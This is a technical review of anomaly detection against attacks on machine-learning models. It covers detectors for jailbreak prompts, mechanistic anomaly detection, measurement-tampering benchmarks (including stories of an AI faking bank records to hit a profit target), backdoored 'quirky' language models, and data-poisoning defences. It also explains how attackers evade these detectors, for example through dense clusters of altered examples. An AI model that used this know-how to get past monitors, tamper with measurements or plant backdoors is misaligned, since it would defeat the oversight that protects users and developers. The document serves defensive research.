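Tests with fixed attacks are conclusive only when a detector fails, which means that anyone with standard attack software can get past it. If the detector succeeds, the test shows only that it can detect those particular attacks, with those settings, on that model. This is enough to compare two scores under equal conditions or to find out which part of a method makes it effective, but it provides little evidence about untried attacks.

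Some of the detectors have also had help. Kernel density, LID and Mahalanobis distance need only normal data, but the versions with the best results feed several such scores into a logistic regression trained on attacked images. Lee and colleagues measured how much this help matters. They trained each detector either on the attack it would face or only on FGSM. The AUCs for a CIFAR-10 network of the DenseNet type were:

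| Detector | Attack faced | Trained on that attack | Trained on FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density and highest probability | BIM | 0.968 | 0.031 |
| Density and highest probability | CW | 0.587 | 0.532 |
| LID | BIM | 0.997 | 0.946 |
| LID | CW | 0.801 | 0.715 |
| Mahalanobis | BIM | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Mahalanobis | CW | 0.873 | 0.880 |

The first detector had an AUC of 0.031, so it ranked the images almost exactly backwards. Ma and colleagues found the same with dropout uncertainty, which had an AUC of 0.027 on the long version of BIM after training on FGSM. They suggest that BIM had moved the images far beyond the boundary, where the network is unusually certain. A detector that has learned from FGSM to treat uncertainty as a sign of an attack then ranks the images in the wrong order. As with ML-LOO on tree ensembles, the defender would not know to reverse the score.

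Mahalanobis distance held up much better in the table, probably because all of these attacks push the features away from the class centres. But on a ResNet trained on SVHN, its AUC against DeepFool fell from 0.957 to 0.722 when the detector was trained only on FGSM.

A detector can fail in this way even when the kind of attack stays the same. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) used only MNIST and CIFAR-10 but varied how confident the wrong answers were, and found limits to what LID could detect. LID was also ineffective on adversarial examples that they made on one network and used against another. Many attackers have to work this way because they can't see inside the model they want to fool.

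## Tests on language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a logit for every entry in a large vocabulary at each step. Detectors can use its logits, probabilities and hidden features, as they do with an image classifier. Attacks are harder to define, because an attacker can rewrite a whole prompt and there is no obvious equivalent of a change of 8/255 per colour value. Some tests therefore involve detecting when a model has reached an ordinary answer in an unusual way, and others involve detecting prompts meant to make the model break its rules.

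### The diamond and the camera

Mechanistic anomaly detection means trying to identify when a model produces an answer for a different reason than usual. Paul Christiano described the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit he founded. He imagines a diamond in a vault, several cameras, and a model that is excellent at predicting what the cameras will show over the next hour. The model might predict that they will show the diamond in its place because it will still be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras.

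The two predictions can match pixel for pixel, in which case a detector that stores only outputs cannot tell them apart. Christiano proposes looking at how the model arrives at the prediction. One first takes trusted cases, in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault, and looks for an explanation of the steady picture, for example that the cameras keep receiving light from the same stable arrangement of atoms. One then checks whether that explanation still accounts for the prediction in a new case. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same but the explanation fails.

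The detector here should flag an input only if the model handles it in a new way, whether or not the input itself looks unusual. Ordinary outlier detection looks for unusual inputs instead. Distance from a reference set can't by itself distinguish unusual handling from an unusual input, since hidden features can be unusual simply because the input is.

ARC had no adequate definition of "explanation" and named finding one as a major goal. The experiments below use a simpler substitute, applying scores such as LOF and Mahalanobis distance to a model's hidden features. This relies on the assumption that those features are statistical outliers when the model works in an unusual way.

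### Measurement tampering

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four text data sets around the same problem. In one, each input is a short Python program that represents the vault as a list initially containing a diamond. A protector and a robber each take several actions, and the program then prints three measurements: the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and a description that should include the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, and the protector rewrites the functions that report the shine and the description. All three measurements still indicate a diamond, which Roger and colleagues call a fake positive.

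The trusted programs use only simple actions that can't fool the measurements. The untrusted programs also use harder actions, and 10% of these programs are fake positives while 40% are real positives. The learner gets the measurements for all programs but no labels showing which untrusted positives are fake. The test is whether its score ranks real positives above fake ones.

Another data set consists of stories about an AI that has to reach a profit target. In some of them, the AI fakes the bank records instead of making the money. The untrusted stories also include AIs that make the money through hacking or forgery, so a detector that flags any shady behaviour will raise false alarms.

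The techniques that Roger and colleagues tested beat simple baselines on most of the data sets, but left clear room for improvement. The researchers aimed to retrain the model as a classifier of what really happened, so their results are better evidence of how hard the problem is than of how well anomaly scores work. The tampering was also artificial, because they constructed it themselves instead of training a model to tamper.

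### Models that answer in two ways

Johnston and colleagues directly tested anomaly scores on the two language models they had trained to switch between their best answer and a faulty rule, depending on a name in the prompt. A typical prompt asks whether a named character thinks that a certain city has more than a certain number of inhabitants. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt used any of 16 "Alice-like" names, and to follow a rule that is only sometimes right when it used any of 16 "Bob-like" names. Johnston and colleagues call a model "quirky" to the extent that it switches in this way.

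The detectors were fitted on easy questions with the first four Alice-like names and tested on hard questions with the last twelve names of each kind. A detector therefore had to accept Alice-like prompts with unfamiliar names and harder questions, while flagging the Bob-like ones. The test names were new to the detectors but not to the models, which had seen every name in training and could not otherwise have known which way to answer.

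The mean AUROCs, over nine or ten tasks depending on the model, were as follows. "Activations" are the hidden features themselves.

| Features and score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, LOF | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations, Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Attribution, LOF | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Activations, with an unlabelled test batch | 0.936 | 0.791 |

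The results behind these averages differ widely between tasks. The next table compares LOF, which scores one prompt at a time, with the best method that also uses the unlabelled test prompts as a batch. "Inference" means judging whether one sentence follows from another, and SciQ is a set of science questions.

| Task | Mistral, LOF | Mistral, batch | Llama, LOF | Llama, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
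| Addition | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.919 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.581 | 0.538 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.846 | 1.000 | 0.583 | 0.622 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.658 | 0.975 | 0.488 | 0.789 |
| Inference | 0.513 | 0.814 | 0.558 | 0.571 |
| SciQ | 0.619 | 0.637 | 0.572 | 0.386 |

Detection was nearly perfect on arithmetic for both models. On the other tasks, it ranged from nearly perfect to no better than guessing, and it was much worse on Llama than on the other model.

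Some of the low figures for Llama don't measure how well the detectors work, because Llama never learned to switch its way of answering on the hard hemisphere, inference and SciQ questions, leaving nothing to detect. The averages for Llama include these three tasks. Without them, LOF would average 0.84 and Mahalanobis distance 0.86. Llama did learn to switch on city populations and sentiment, so this can't explain why LOF did little or no better than guessing on those two tasks.

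Another problem with SciQ is that more than 99% of the correct answers to the easy questions were "true", while more than 99% of those to the hard ones were "false". The normal test prompts therefore differed from the trusted ones in almost every answer. Johnston and colleagues call this shift extreme and unintended, but kept the task to test how well detectors work under such a shift. It doesn't always ruin detection, since LOF still reached 0.987 on Mistral with the population questions, which had a similar imbalance.

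### The features matter more than the score

LOF did slightly better than Mahalanobis distance on average, although Mahalanobis distance was ahead in an earlier EleutherAI report on the Mistral experiments. The choice between them hardly mattered. Their AUROCs had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers, and where one failed, the other usually failed too.

More elaborate ways of processing the activations gave much the same results. One used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The score was the number of active features that had never been active on a trusted prompt. Its AUROCs correlated at 0.99 with those of Mahalanobis distance.

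Attribution features gave a more independent signal, with a correlation of only 0.60 with the activation-based Mahalanobis detector. They estimate how much the difference between the logits for "Yes" and "No" would change if one replaced the output of a part of the model with its average. They therefore show which parts the answer depends on, and so are closer than activations to Christiano's idea of a reason. On the inference task, LOF's score on Mistral rose from 0.513 with activations to 0.957 with attributions, but on sentiment it fell from 0.658 to 0.432. Simply combining the two kinds of features did not improve the average, and a defender without examples of the faulty behaviour would not know which kind to trust on a new task.

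### Why small differences get lost

EleutherAI looked for the cause of the poor results on Llama in the hidden features. It measured how far apart the Alice-like and Bob-like prompts lie in a layer:

S = (distance between the two centres)² / (total variance of the features)

This separation, S, predicted the results of Mahalanobis distance very well. Johnston and colleagues report that no detector did well when S was below 0.01 and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama's separation was lower than Mistral's.

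A similar pattern appears when distances are measured in many dimensions, because normal variation in the other features can hide a change in one. If a layer has 1,000 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the faulty rule shifts one of them by 4, S is about 0.016. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a normal prompt is about 1,000, with a standard deviation of 45, and the shift adds only 16, so the AUC is about 0.60. A shift of 10 raises S to about 0.1 and the AUC to 0.93.

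The calculation also shows how a batch can help. If half the prompts in a batch have the shift of 4, the variance of the affected feature across the batch is 5 instead of 1, so the feature stands out. A score based on it alone would have an AUC above 0.99. Quantum entropy, the best method in the experiments, works in a similar way. It rescales the features so that the trusted prompts vary equally in every direction, then gives extra weight to the directions in which the test batch varies most. A tight cluster of attacks therefore raises the scores of the prompts in it, whereas LOF on pooled data can score such a cluster as normal.

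The benefit of a batch depends on having many anomalies of the same kind. If only 1% of the prompts had the shift, the variance of that feature would be 1.16, which is hard to distinguish from chance variation among 1,000 features. EleutherAI points out that Bob has a single faulty strategy, and that a batch might help less if every anomaly were of a new type. A detector that waits for a batch also cannot stop the first harmful answer.

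Llama's faulty answers were less confident than Mistral's, which may be why its hidden features were closer together. But Llama's behaviour still changed clearly on some tasks where detection failed. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice without these methods reliably detecting it, and made further work on them a lower priority.

### What more names revealed

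In an earlier version of the experiment, every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous one the name Bob. EleutherAI used a two-step detector. For each layer, it trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the model's output from that layer's activations, using only Alice's easy questions. The detector then used the list of the probes' predictions for a prompt as its features and computed an anomaly score by comparing this list with those for trusted prompts. The idea was that the probes would keep predicting what the model would answer if it reasoned normally. If the model followed Bob's rule instead, the predictions should form an unusual pattern across the layers.

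The mean AUROC was 0.95, and it was close to 0.99 on tasks where the models were strongly quirky. The results were significantly worse with more names. The researchers had expected little change, because a good probe should ignore the name.

This is probably because the original task allowed a shortcut. All the trusted prompts contained "Alice", so a detector could succeed by noticing that the name had changed, without detecting anything about the reasoning. With twelve new Alice-like names in the test, a new name no longer indicates the faulty rule. Johnston and colleagues ran the same comparison with Mahalanobis distance on activations. Adding names worsened the result or left it unchanged on every task except modular addition.

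The new version may not remove the shortcut entirely. LOF on Mistral's activations had an AUROC of 0.807 on questions where Alice and Bob would answer differently and 0.841 on questions where they would answer the same, so the detector was not simply reacting to wrong answers. This is the desired result if the model follows Bob's rule even when that rule gives the right answer. But the models also had to learn which names are Bob-like, and a score that reflects only how the model classifies names would produce the same pattern.

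### Prompts that try to make a model break its rules

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt written to get around this training. Unlike the tests on quirky models, tests on jailbreaks involve an attacker, who can change every word of the prompt.

The most obvious anomaly score for text is perplexity, which measures how improbable a model finds the text. If the model gives each token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (Candogan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a perplexity filter on Llama 2. The filter caught 98.6% of the prompts from GCG, an automated method whose prompts contain unintelligible text, but none from AutoDAN, whose prompts read naturally.

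Perplexity can also be lower for attacks than for harmless prompts. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUC of 0.007 for perplexity on an attack whose prompts follow a fixed format, because nearly all of these prompts were more predictable than the harmless ones. The density model that scored house numbers as more typical than its own training photographs failed in the same way.

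### Confidence in the first token

Chen and colleagues propose a detector whose score is the probability of the most likely first token in the model's answer. A low score is suspicious. The idea is that a jailbreak creates a conflict between the model's objectives, or falls outside what its safety training covered, and so lowers the model's confidence in the first token.

Two adjustments widen the gap in the model's confidence between harmless prompts and jailbreaks. The first puts a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant" in front of the prompt, which raises confidence more on harmless prompts. The second divides the logits by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. This can change which of two prompts has the higher top probability. At a temperature of 1, for example, logits of 10, 9 and 1 give a top probability of 0.73, and logits of 10, 8 and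 8 give 0.79. At a temperature of 2, the values are 0.62 and 0.58. The second prompt's probability falls more because that prompt has two strong alternatives to the top token, while the first has only one.

The AUCs against AutoDAN were:

| Version | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Guanaco 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence alone | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| With temperature | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
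| With instruction | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| With both | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Most of the improvement comes from the instruction. On Vicuna, confidence alone ranks the prompts almost backwards, because the optimised attack makes the model more confident than harmless prompts do. Model uncertainty had the same weakness on tree ensembles and image classifiers. The instruction corrects the order on Vicuna, but the AUC is still only 0.80.

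The full method adds little running time. It took 396 seconds on a set of prompts that the model needed 394 seconds to answer without it. But it still relies somewhat on attack examples, because Chen and colleagues chose the temperature that gave the best detection on training data.

### Logits of the first few tokens

Candogan and colleagues record the negative logarithms of the 50 highest probabilities at each of the first five token positions in the answer, which gives 250 numbers per prompt. They then train a support vector machine on these numbers to separate attacks from harmless prompts. This is not pure anomaly detection, because the training set contains successful attacks made with the same methods as those in the test set.

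On Llama 2, the detector caught 99.8% of GCG prompts and all AutoDAN prompts, and it flagged at most 0.25% of the prompts in either of two harmless data sets. On Vicuna 13B, it caught 99% of GCG prompts and 96% of AutoDAN prompts, but only 79% and 84% of the prompts from two other attacks. It also flagged about 12% of harmless prompts.

OpenAI's models return only the five most probable tokens at each position, so Candogan and colleagues used the first 25 positions for these models instead of the first five.

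| Model | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 87% | 10% |
| GPT-4 | 85% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91% | 13% |

The GPT-4 figure comes from only 40 attacks. The detector caught all 25 from AutoDAN but only 9 of the 15 from GCG. It also wrongly flags about one harmless prompt in ten, so a service could use such a detector to select prompts for a closer check, but hardly to block them outright.

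Candogan and colleagues found that the probabilities for the first token were more evenly spread after an attack, while Chen and colleagues found the reverse for AutoDAN on Vicuna. A classifier trained on attacks can learn the direction of the difference, but a simple threshold can't. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) detects harmful prompts from how the entropy of the model's predictions changes between layers. Because the direction can vary, it sets the direction of the score separately for each model, which again requires some harmful prompts.

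### Neighbours in every layer

Other detectors compare the hidden features of a prompt with stored ones. The detector in *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026), which is close to the basic procedure of anomaly detection, tries to separate how a prompt presents a request from what it asks for. It stores the presentation part for about 1,200 harmless prompts, then scores a new prompt by how much of its presentation part lies outside the directions in which the stored ones vary. The threshold is the 95th percentile of harmless prompts' scores, so roughly one harmless prompt in twenty should exceed it.

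*SALLIE* (2026) also stores malicious prompts. In each layer, it scores an input by the share of its nearest neighbours that are malicious, then averages these scores over a range of layers. Averaging discards the order of the layers, which may be informative.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that compares each new prompt with a reference set of 800 harmless and 800 openly malicious prompts, but no jailbreaks. In each layer, the detector ranks all 1,600 from nearest to farthest from the new prompt. To reduce noise, it averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless prompts instead of using only the nearest one. This average is 5.5 if those ten are also the nearest prompts overall, and 15.5 if ten malicious prompts are nearer than all of them.

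The result is a list of ranks, one per layer. Harmless prompts should have low ranks in every layer. A jailbreak starts from a malicious request, so it should lie near the malicious prompts in some layers and move towards the harmless ones in later layers, where the model is about to comply. An isolation forest trained on the lists from harmless prompts flags prompts whose lists look different.

Zhang and colleagues tested this method on four models with ten kinds of attack. The mean AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.95 on each model, and the lowest result for any single attack was 0.835. The best competing method overall, in which another language model judges the prompt, averaged about 0.85. All four models date from 2023 or 2024 and have seven or eight billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the much more capable models of 2026. Detection might be worse on those models, since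 in the quirky-model experiments it was worse on the more capable of the two models.

The choice of anomaly detector mattered more here than in those experiments. On Llama 2, the isolation forest averaged 0.938 over three of the attacks, compared with 0.878 for a one-class support vector machine and 0.814 for a method based on principal components.

Harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history, are a harder test of false alarms. With thresholds set for about 5% false alarms on ordinary prompts, the detector flagged 2% of the dangerous-sounding ones, while the rival method that queries another language model flagged 55%. The new detector had an advantage in this comparison because its reference set included 200 prompts from the same collection. When Zhang and colleagues gave the rival methods similar examples, most raised fewer false alarms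 on these prompts, but many also missed more attacks.

A detector's test results also depend on how unusual the chosen attacks are. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) measured the distance from each of eleven held-out attack sources to the nearest source its detector already covered. This distance had a correlation of 0.98 with how well the detector recognised the new source. Part of this correlation is probably built in, because the distance is calculated from the same kind of density estimate that such a detector uses. Even so, an average over very unusual attacks can overstate how well a detector will handle a new attack that resembles familiar prompts.

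The AUROC again doesn't show how well detectors work at very low false positive rates. Zhang and colleagues measured how many GCG attacks three detectors caught under Llama 2-era test conditions at different limits on the false positive rate. HiddenDetect compares the hidden features with a direction associated with refusals, and HSF is a small classifier trained on the last layer.

| False positive rate | Neighbour ranks | HiddenDetect | HSF |
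|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19% | 3% | 12% |
| 1% | 74% | 52% | 19% |
| 5% | 93% | 83% | 31% |
| 10% | 95% | 88% | 43% |

Relaxing the limit from 5% to 10% raises the share of attacks the best detector catches by only two percentage points. Tightening the limit from 1% to 0.1% makes it miss about three quarters of the attacks it would have caught at 1%.

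## Tests on training data that someone has altered

Before a model is in use, an attacker can also poison it by altering some of its training examples. The simplest kind of poisoning makes the model less accurate in general. For example, a linear classifier fits its boundary to all of its training points, so a single point far out on the wrong side can pull the boundary out of place.

A backdoor is harder to notice, because the model still behaves normally on ordinary inputs. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch, to some training pictures and gives those pictures a chosen label. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small magenta square on pictures labelled "airliner". A model trained on these pictures learns to associate the square with airliners, and may then label a military jet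 "airliner" whenever the square appears. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to pictures that already have the target label, so no label looks wrong.

### A reference set that may be poisoned

A detector for live inputs compares each one with a record of trusted inputs, but someone cleaning a training set often has no such record. Any example could be altered, including those used for comparison, so the task is outlier detection rather than novelty detection. The model that supplies the hidden features may have learned from the altered examples too. This can help the defender, because a model with a backdoor responds strongly to the trigger, and that response can distinguish the altered examples from the rest.

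False alarms matter less in checks on training data than in live use, because the defender loses only one training example out of many for each false alarm, and nobody is waiting for an answer.

### Backdoors in image-text models

Huang and colleagues looked for backdoors in the training data of CLIP models, which learn from pictures and captions collected from the web. Training gives a picture and its own caption similar features, and pushes apart the features of pictures and captions that don't belong together. The researchers used 2.3 million pairs from CC3M, a public collection. One attack used a patch as the trigger and captions about bananas. Altering 0.01% of the pairs, or about 230, was enough for it to succeed every time on one type of network.

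Their detector first trains CLIP on the untrusted data. It then compares each picture's features with those of a random batch of 2,048 pairs, using k = 16.

Backdoored pictures have unusually sparse neighbourhoods in such a batch. They share a trigger and similar captions, so training groups them together, away from clean pictures. But at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch with one backdoored picture contains on average only 0.2 others, and about 81% of the time it contains none. The backdoored picture's 16 nearest neighbours are then all distant clean pictures, while a clean picture usually has similar pictures much closer to it.

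Huang and colleagues sample batches to save time, but the sampling may also help the detector work. In the full collection, the 230 backdoored pictures could be one another's nearest neighbours, so a search for 16 neighbours might not find any clean pictures.

The researchers tested several scores, including the two relatives of LOF mentioned above. Simplified LOF (SLOF) averages the ratio k-distance(q) / k-distance(o) over the neighbours o of a point q, and needs one fewer round of neighbour searches than LOF. Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues (2024) introduced the dimensionality-aware outlier score (DAO) in *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection*. DAO raises each ratio to the power of the local intrinsic dimensionality estimated at o before averaging, which can change which point looks more unusual. Suppose all of one point's ratios are 1.5 in a region of dimension 2, and all of another's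 are 1.2 in a region of dimension 10. SLOF scores the first point higher (1.5 against 1.2), but DAO scores the second higher (6.2 against 2.25). In their tests on more than 800 data sets, DAO outperformed LOF, SLOF and the k-nearest-neighbour distance, particularly where the local dimension varied a lot within a data set.

On the CLIP data, the correction made little difference. The table gives SLOF's results with two image networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT). "False positives" means the share of clean pictures flagged at a threshold that catches 95% of the altered ones.

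| Attack | Share altered | ResNet AUC | ResNet false positives | ViT AUC | ViT false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.01% (ViT: 0.1%) | 0.999 | 0.25% | 0.964 | 23% |
| Patch, clean-label | 0.07% | 0.971 | 11% | 0.715 | 79% |
| Photo filter | 0.1% | 0.996 | 0.27% | 0.977 | 13% |
| Faint overlay | 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.03% | 0.884 | 63% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 0.1% | 0.987 | 4.4% | 0.862 | 56% |

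Detection was much weaker with the transformer. Some of the detection failures matter less because the clean-label attack succeeded only 19% of the time. But the overlay attack succeeded 96% of the time, and plain k-distance detected it with an AUC of 0.997, far better than SLOF. Huang and colleagues suggest cleaning the data with a ResNet and then training any other network on what remains.

DAO did less well in a later test. In *BadCLIP++* (2026), it caught between 68% and 94% of the altered examples, depending on which of eleven attacks had produced them, but the comparison doesn't include DAO's false positive rate.

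Even a false positive rate of 0.25% means flagging about 5,750 clean pictures to catch some 220 altered ones. This would be a poor result if a person had to check each alarm, but it is acceptable for filtering training data. Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retrained the ResNet model from scratch. The patch attack's success rate fell from 100% to zero, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell only from 17.0% to 16.2%. Two attacks still worked some of the time. The photo-filter attack succeeded 9.6% of the time, down from 79%, and the attack with several targets succeeded 15% of the time, down from 75%.

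Losing a tenth of the data did so little harm partly because many of the outliers were worthless, such as placeholder images stating that a picture was no longer available. The scores also exposed a backdoor that apparently nobody had planted. The collection contained 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. Huang and colleagues reconstructed a trigger from them, and it redirected 92% of test pictures in their own model and 99% in a model that others had released. As a check, they built triggers for an arbitrary class in the same way, and these worked only 45% and 13% of the time, respectively.

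Scoring the whole collection took about 15 minutes on four A100 processors, compared with 11 hours for a method designed specifically to find backdoors. The 15 minutes don't include the training that the detector needs first, which takes roughly 100 processor-hours, or the retraining afterwards, so scoring is a very small part of the total computing time.

### When altered examples form a dense cluster

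Local density fails to reveal altered examples when there are enough of them to be one another's neighbours. Suppose each training example gives a single number. Eight clean examples give 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 70, and four altered ones give 200, 201, 202 and 203. Nobody knows which examples were altered, so LOF compares all twelve with one another.

With k = 2, both neighbours of every altered example are also altered. For 200, the reachability distances are 1 from 201 and 2 from 202, so the average is 1.5. The average is also 1.5 for the other three. All four have the same density as their neighbours, so each has a LOF of 1.

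With k = 4, each altered example runs out of altered neighbours and has to include the clean example at 70. Its k-distance jumps to at least 130, and its average reachability distance becomes 131.5. The average for the example at 70 is only 30, so

LOF(200) = (1 + 1 + 1 + 131.5/30) / 4 = 1.85

| k | LOF of altered examples | LOF of clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.83 to 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.85 | 0.86 to 1.21 |
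| 6 | 2.18 to 2.20 | 0.95 to 1.04 |

At k = 2, half of the clean examples look more suspicious than any altered one, even though the altered ones are 130 away from the nearest clean example. A tight, isolated group of m altered examples can go undetected in this way whenever k is smaller than m.

Huang and colleagues observed this failure with the patch trigger, but only at a high poisoning rate.

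| Share altered | Altered pictures expected per batch | k | AUC of k-distance | AUC of SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1% | 20 | 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 102 | 16 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| 10% | 205 | 16 | 0.954 | 0.630 |
| 10% | 205 | 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Raising k to 256, above the expected number of altered pictures in a batch, restored detection. With the smaller k, SLOF still worked at 5%, although the numerical example would lead us to expect trouble already at 1%, where a batch holds about 20 altered pictures. The altered pictures were evidently packed less tightly than in the example, since even at 5% an altered picture's 16th nearest neighbour was further away than a clean picture's.

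Huang and colleagues consider such high rates unrealistic for web-scale data. They cite an estimate that altering 0.01% of a collection would cost about $10, but altering 0.1% would cost $10,000. This argument doesn't apply to a small data set, where 10% may be only a few hundred examples.

A defender can also look for suspicious groups of training examples instead of isolated ones. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) clusters the examples by the model's hidden features. With 10% of the handwritten-digit data altered, this separated altered from clean examples almost perfectly, and it did nearly as well at 15% and 33%. Clustering the raw images at 10% was only 59% accurate, so the method needed the model's features. A cluster could also be a legitimate subgroup, and trusted data can help the defender tell the difference. *Universal Detection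 of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (2023) assumes the defender has a few trusted examples of every class for this kind of check.

### LOF on altered text

In *Text-Defend*, Omar and Sukthankar (2023) proposed using LOF to remove adversarial examples from the training data of text classifiers. They mention the dense-cluster problem, warning that an attacker who knows about the filter might produce clusters of examples to defeat it.

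The tests covered three classifiers: BERT (a pretrained transformer), a convolutional network, and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in sequence. The data were Yelp reviews, film reviews and news items, altered by three published attacks, TextBugger, Genetic and DeepWordBug. Kernel PCA reduced the number of dimensions in the text vectors before LOF was applied with k = 20. The original vectors are not specified, so it is unclear whether LOF measured anything about the classifiers' own features.

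The AUC of LOF ranged from 0.73 to 0.95 and was higher than that of DISP, a method that looks for altered words, in every combination of classifier, data set and attack. Results were mixed when LOF was compared with FGWS, which looks for unusually rare words, and Omar and Sukthankar conclude that FGWS is generally better against the Genetic attack. They also claim that filtering restores the classifiers' performance, but report no accuracies after filtering.

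Those figures appear in the successor paper. Omar and Albtosh (2025), in *TextGuard*, give the accuracy under DeepWordBug before and after using LOF:

| Classifier | Yelp | Film reviews | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 10% → 93% | 13% → 88% | 21% → 85% |
| Convolutional network | 10% → 81% | 21% → 75% | 14% → 72% |
| LSTM | 8% → 78% | 19% → 69% | 12% → 66% |

These gains are hard to reconcile with the detection rates in the 2023 paper, where LOF caught 32.6% of DeepWordBug attacks on the convolutional network for film reviews. Even if every caught attack counts as a correct answer and the classifier gets 21% of the rest right, accuracy would be about 46%, not 75%. Including unaltered texts in the count could explain the difference, but neither paper describes doing this.

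Other figures are inconsistent too. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A detector that catches 32.6% of attacks can't have an F1 above about 49%, even with no false alarms, yet the 2023 table gives 55.8% for this case. The reported best settings include a LOF threshold of 0.5, which would flag almost every normal text unless the scores were on a different scale. Omar and Albtosh also report a top F1 of 94.8%, but the earlier table lists that number as an AUC, next to an F1 of 77.6%. They describe their work as the first use of LOF against adversarial text, although *Text-Defend* had already proposed it.

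The attacks were also designed to fool trained classifiers, not to plant a backdoor or spoil training. At most, the two papers suggest that LOF can separate some altered texts from normal ones. They don't show that filtering a poisoned training set restores a classifier's accuracy.

### Does a stronger attack stand out more?

*Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Frederickson, Moore and colleagues, 2018) studied poisoning of LASSO, a linear method that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero. An existing attack placed new training points where they would do the most damage, which tended to be at the edge of the permitted range. The researchers mixed two of these points with 40 legitimate ones from data on spam, credit applications or votes in Congress. They scored the points with LOF, an isolation forest, a one-class support vector machine and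 the distance to the nearest neighbour. Every detector except LOF gave the attack points the highest scores on all three data sets.

When the attack's points had to stay close to legitimate data, they usually no longer stood out, but they also did less damage. On artificial data with two features, one unrestricted point among 50 normal ones cut accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%. A distance detector limited the damage even from attacks it missed, because the attacker had to choose weaker ones to escape it. The strongest of these cut accuracy only to about 94%.

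Later work supports this trade-off for individual points, but an attacker can often make up for weaker points by adding more of them. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) found that less visible points each do less damage to models that predict a number. With enough of these points, the attack still succeeded, and most of the defences tested then made predictions worse than having no defence. They did not test LOF, a local density score, but large numbers of inconspicuous points are a problem for it too.

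Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, found that altering more training examples makes a backdoor harder to remove from a model but easier to detect. In *PiDAn* (2022), a detector missed backdoors when the attacker altered 5% of the data but found them when the attacker altered more than 10%. At 5%, the backdoors worked only 65% of the time on one data set and 80% on another.

Stronger kinds of attack are not consistently easier or harder to detect. In the CLIP tests with a ResNet, the clean-label attack succeeded 95% of the time and was the hardest to detect, while the photo filter attack succeeded less often and was much easier to detect. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) reports that removing the 5% of training examples furthest from the average removed none of the altered ones, although the two attacks tested were among the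 paper's most powerful.

Esfandiari and colleagues prove that, under their definition of an effective attack, poisoning always leaves a statistically detectable difference from the clean data. The theorem assumes a data source that was once clean, and it guarantees only that a test can do better than guessing. The altered examples need not lie in sparse regions.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, argue that density is the wrong thing to measure because it shows how typical an example is, not how it affects training. To succeed, a small set of altered examples must repeatedly push the model in the same direction, which may leave traces such as one phrase attached to very different pictures. Their filter looks for these traces, for example by checking whether similar pictures have similar captions. Across 19 attack set-ups, it removed on average 98.4% of the altered examples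 and 5.4% of the clean ones. It missed some attacks designed to evade it. It also removed examples from unpoisoned data, so many removals are not evidence of an attack.

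## How the number of neighbours, the distance and the reference set change results

Every detector described so far requires someone to choose the number of neighbours, the distance measure, the trusted outputs to store and the threshold before an attack arrives. Most studies that vary these settings use out-of-distribution images and involve no attacker. Their findings on noise, sample size and false alarms should still apply to attacks, because those depend mainly on the normal data. Their rankings of distance measures may not apply, because an attacker can search for inputs whose outputs score as normal under the chosen measure, while ordinary unfamiliar images are not designed to evade it.

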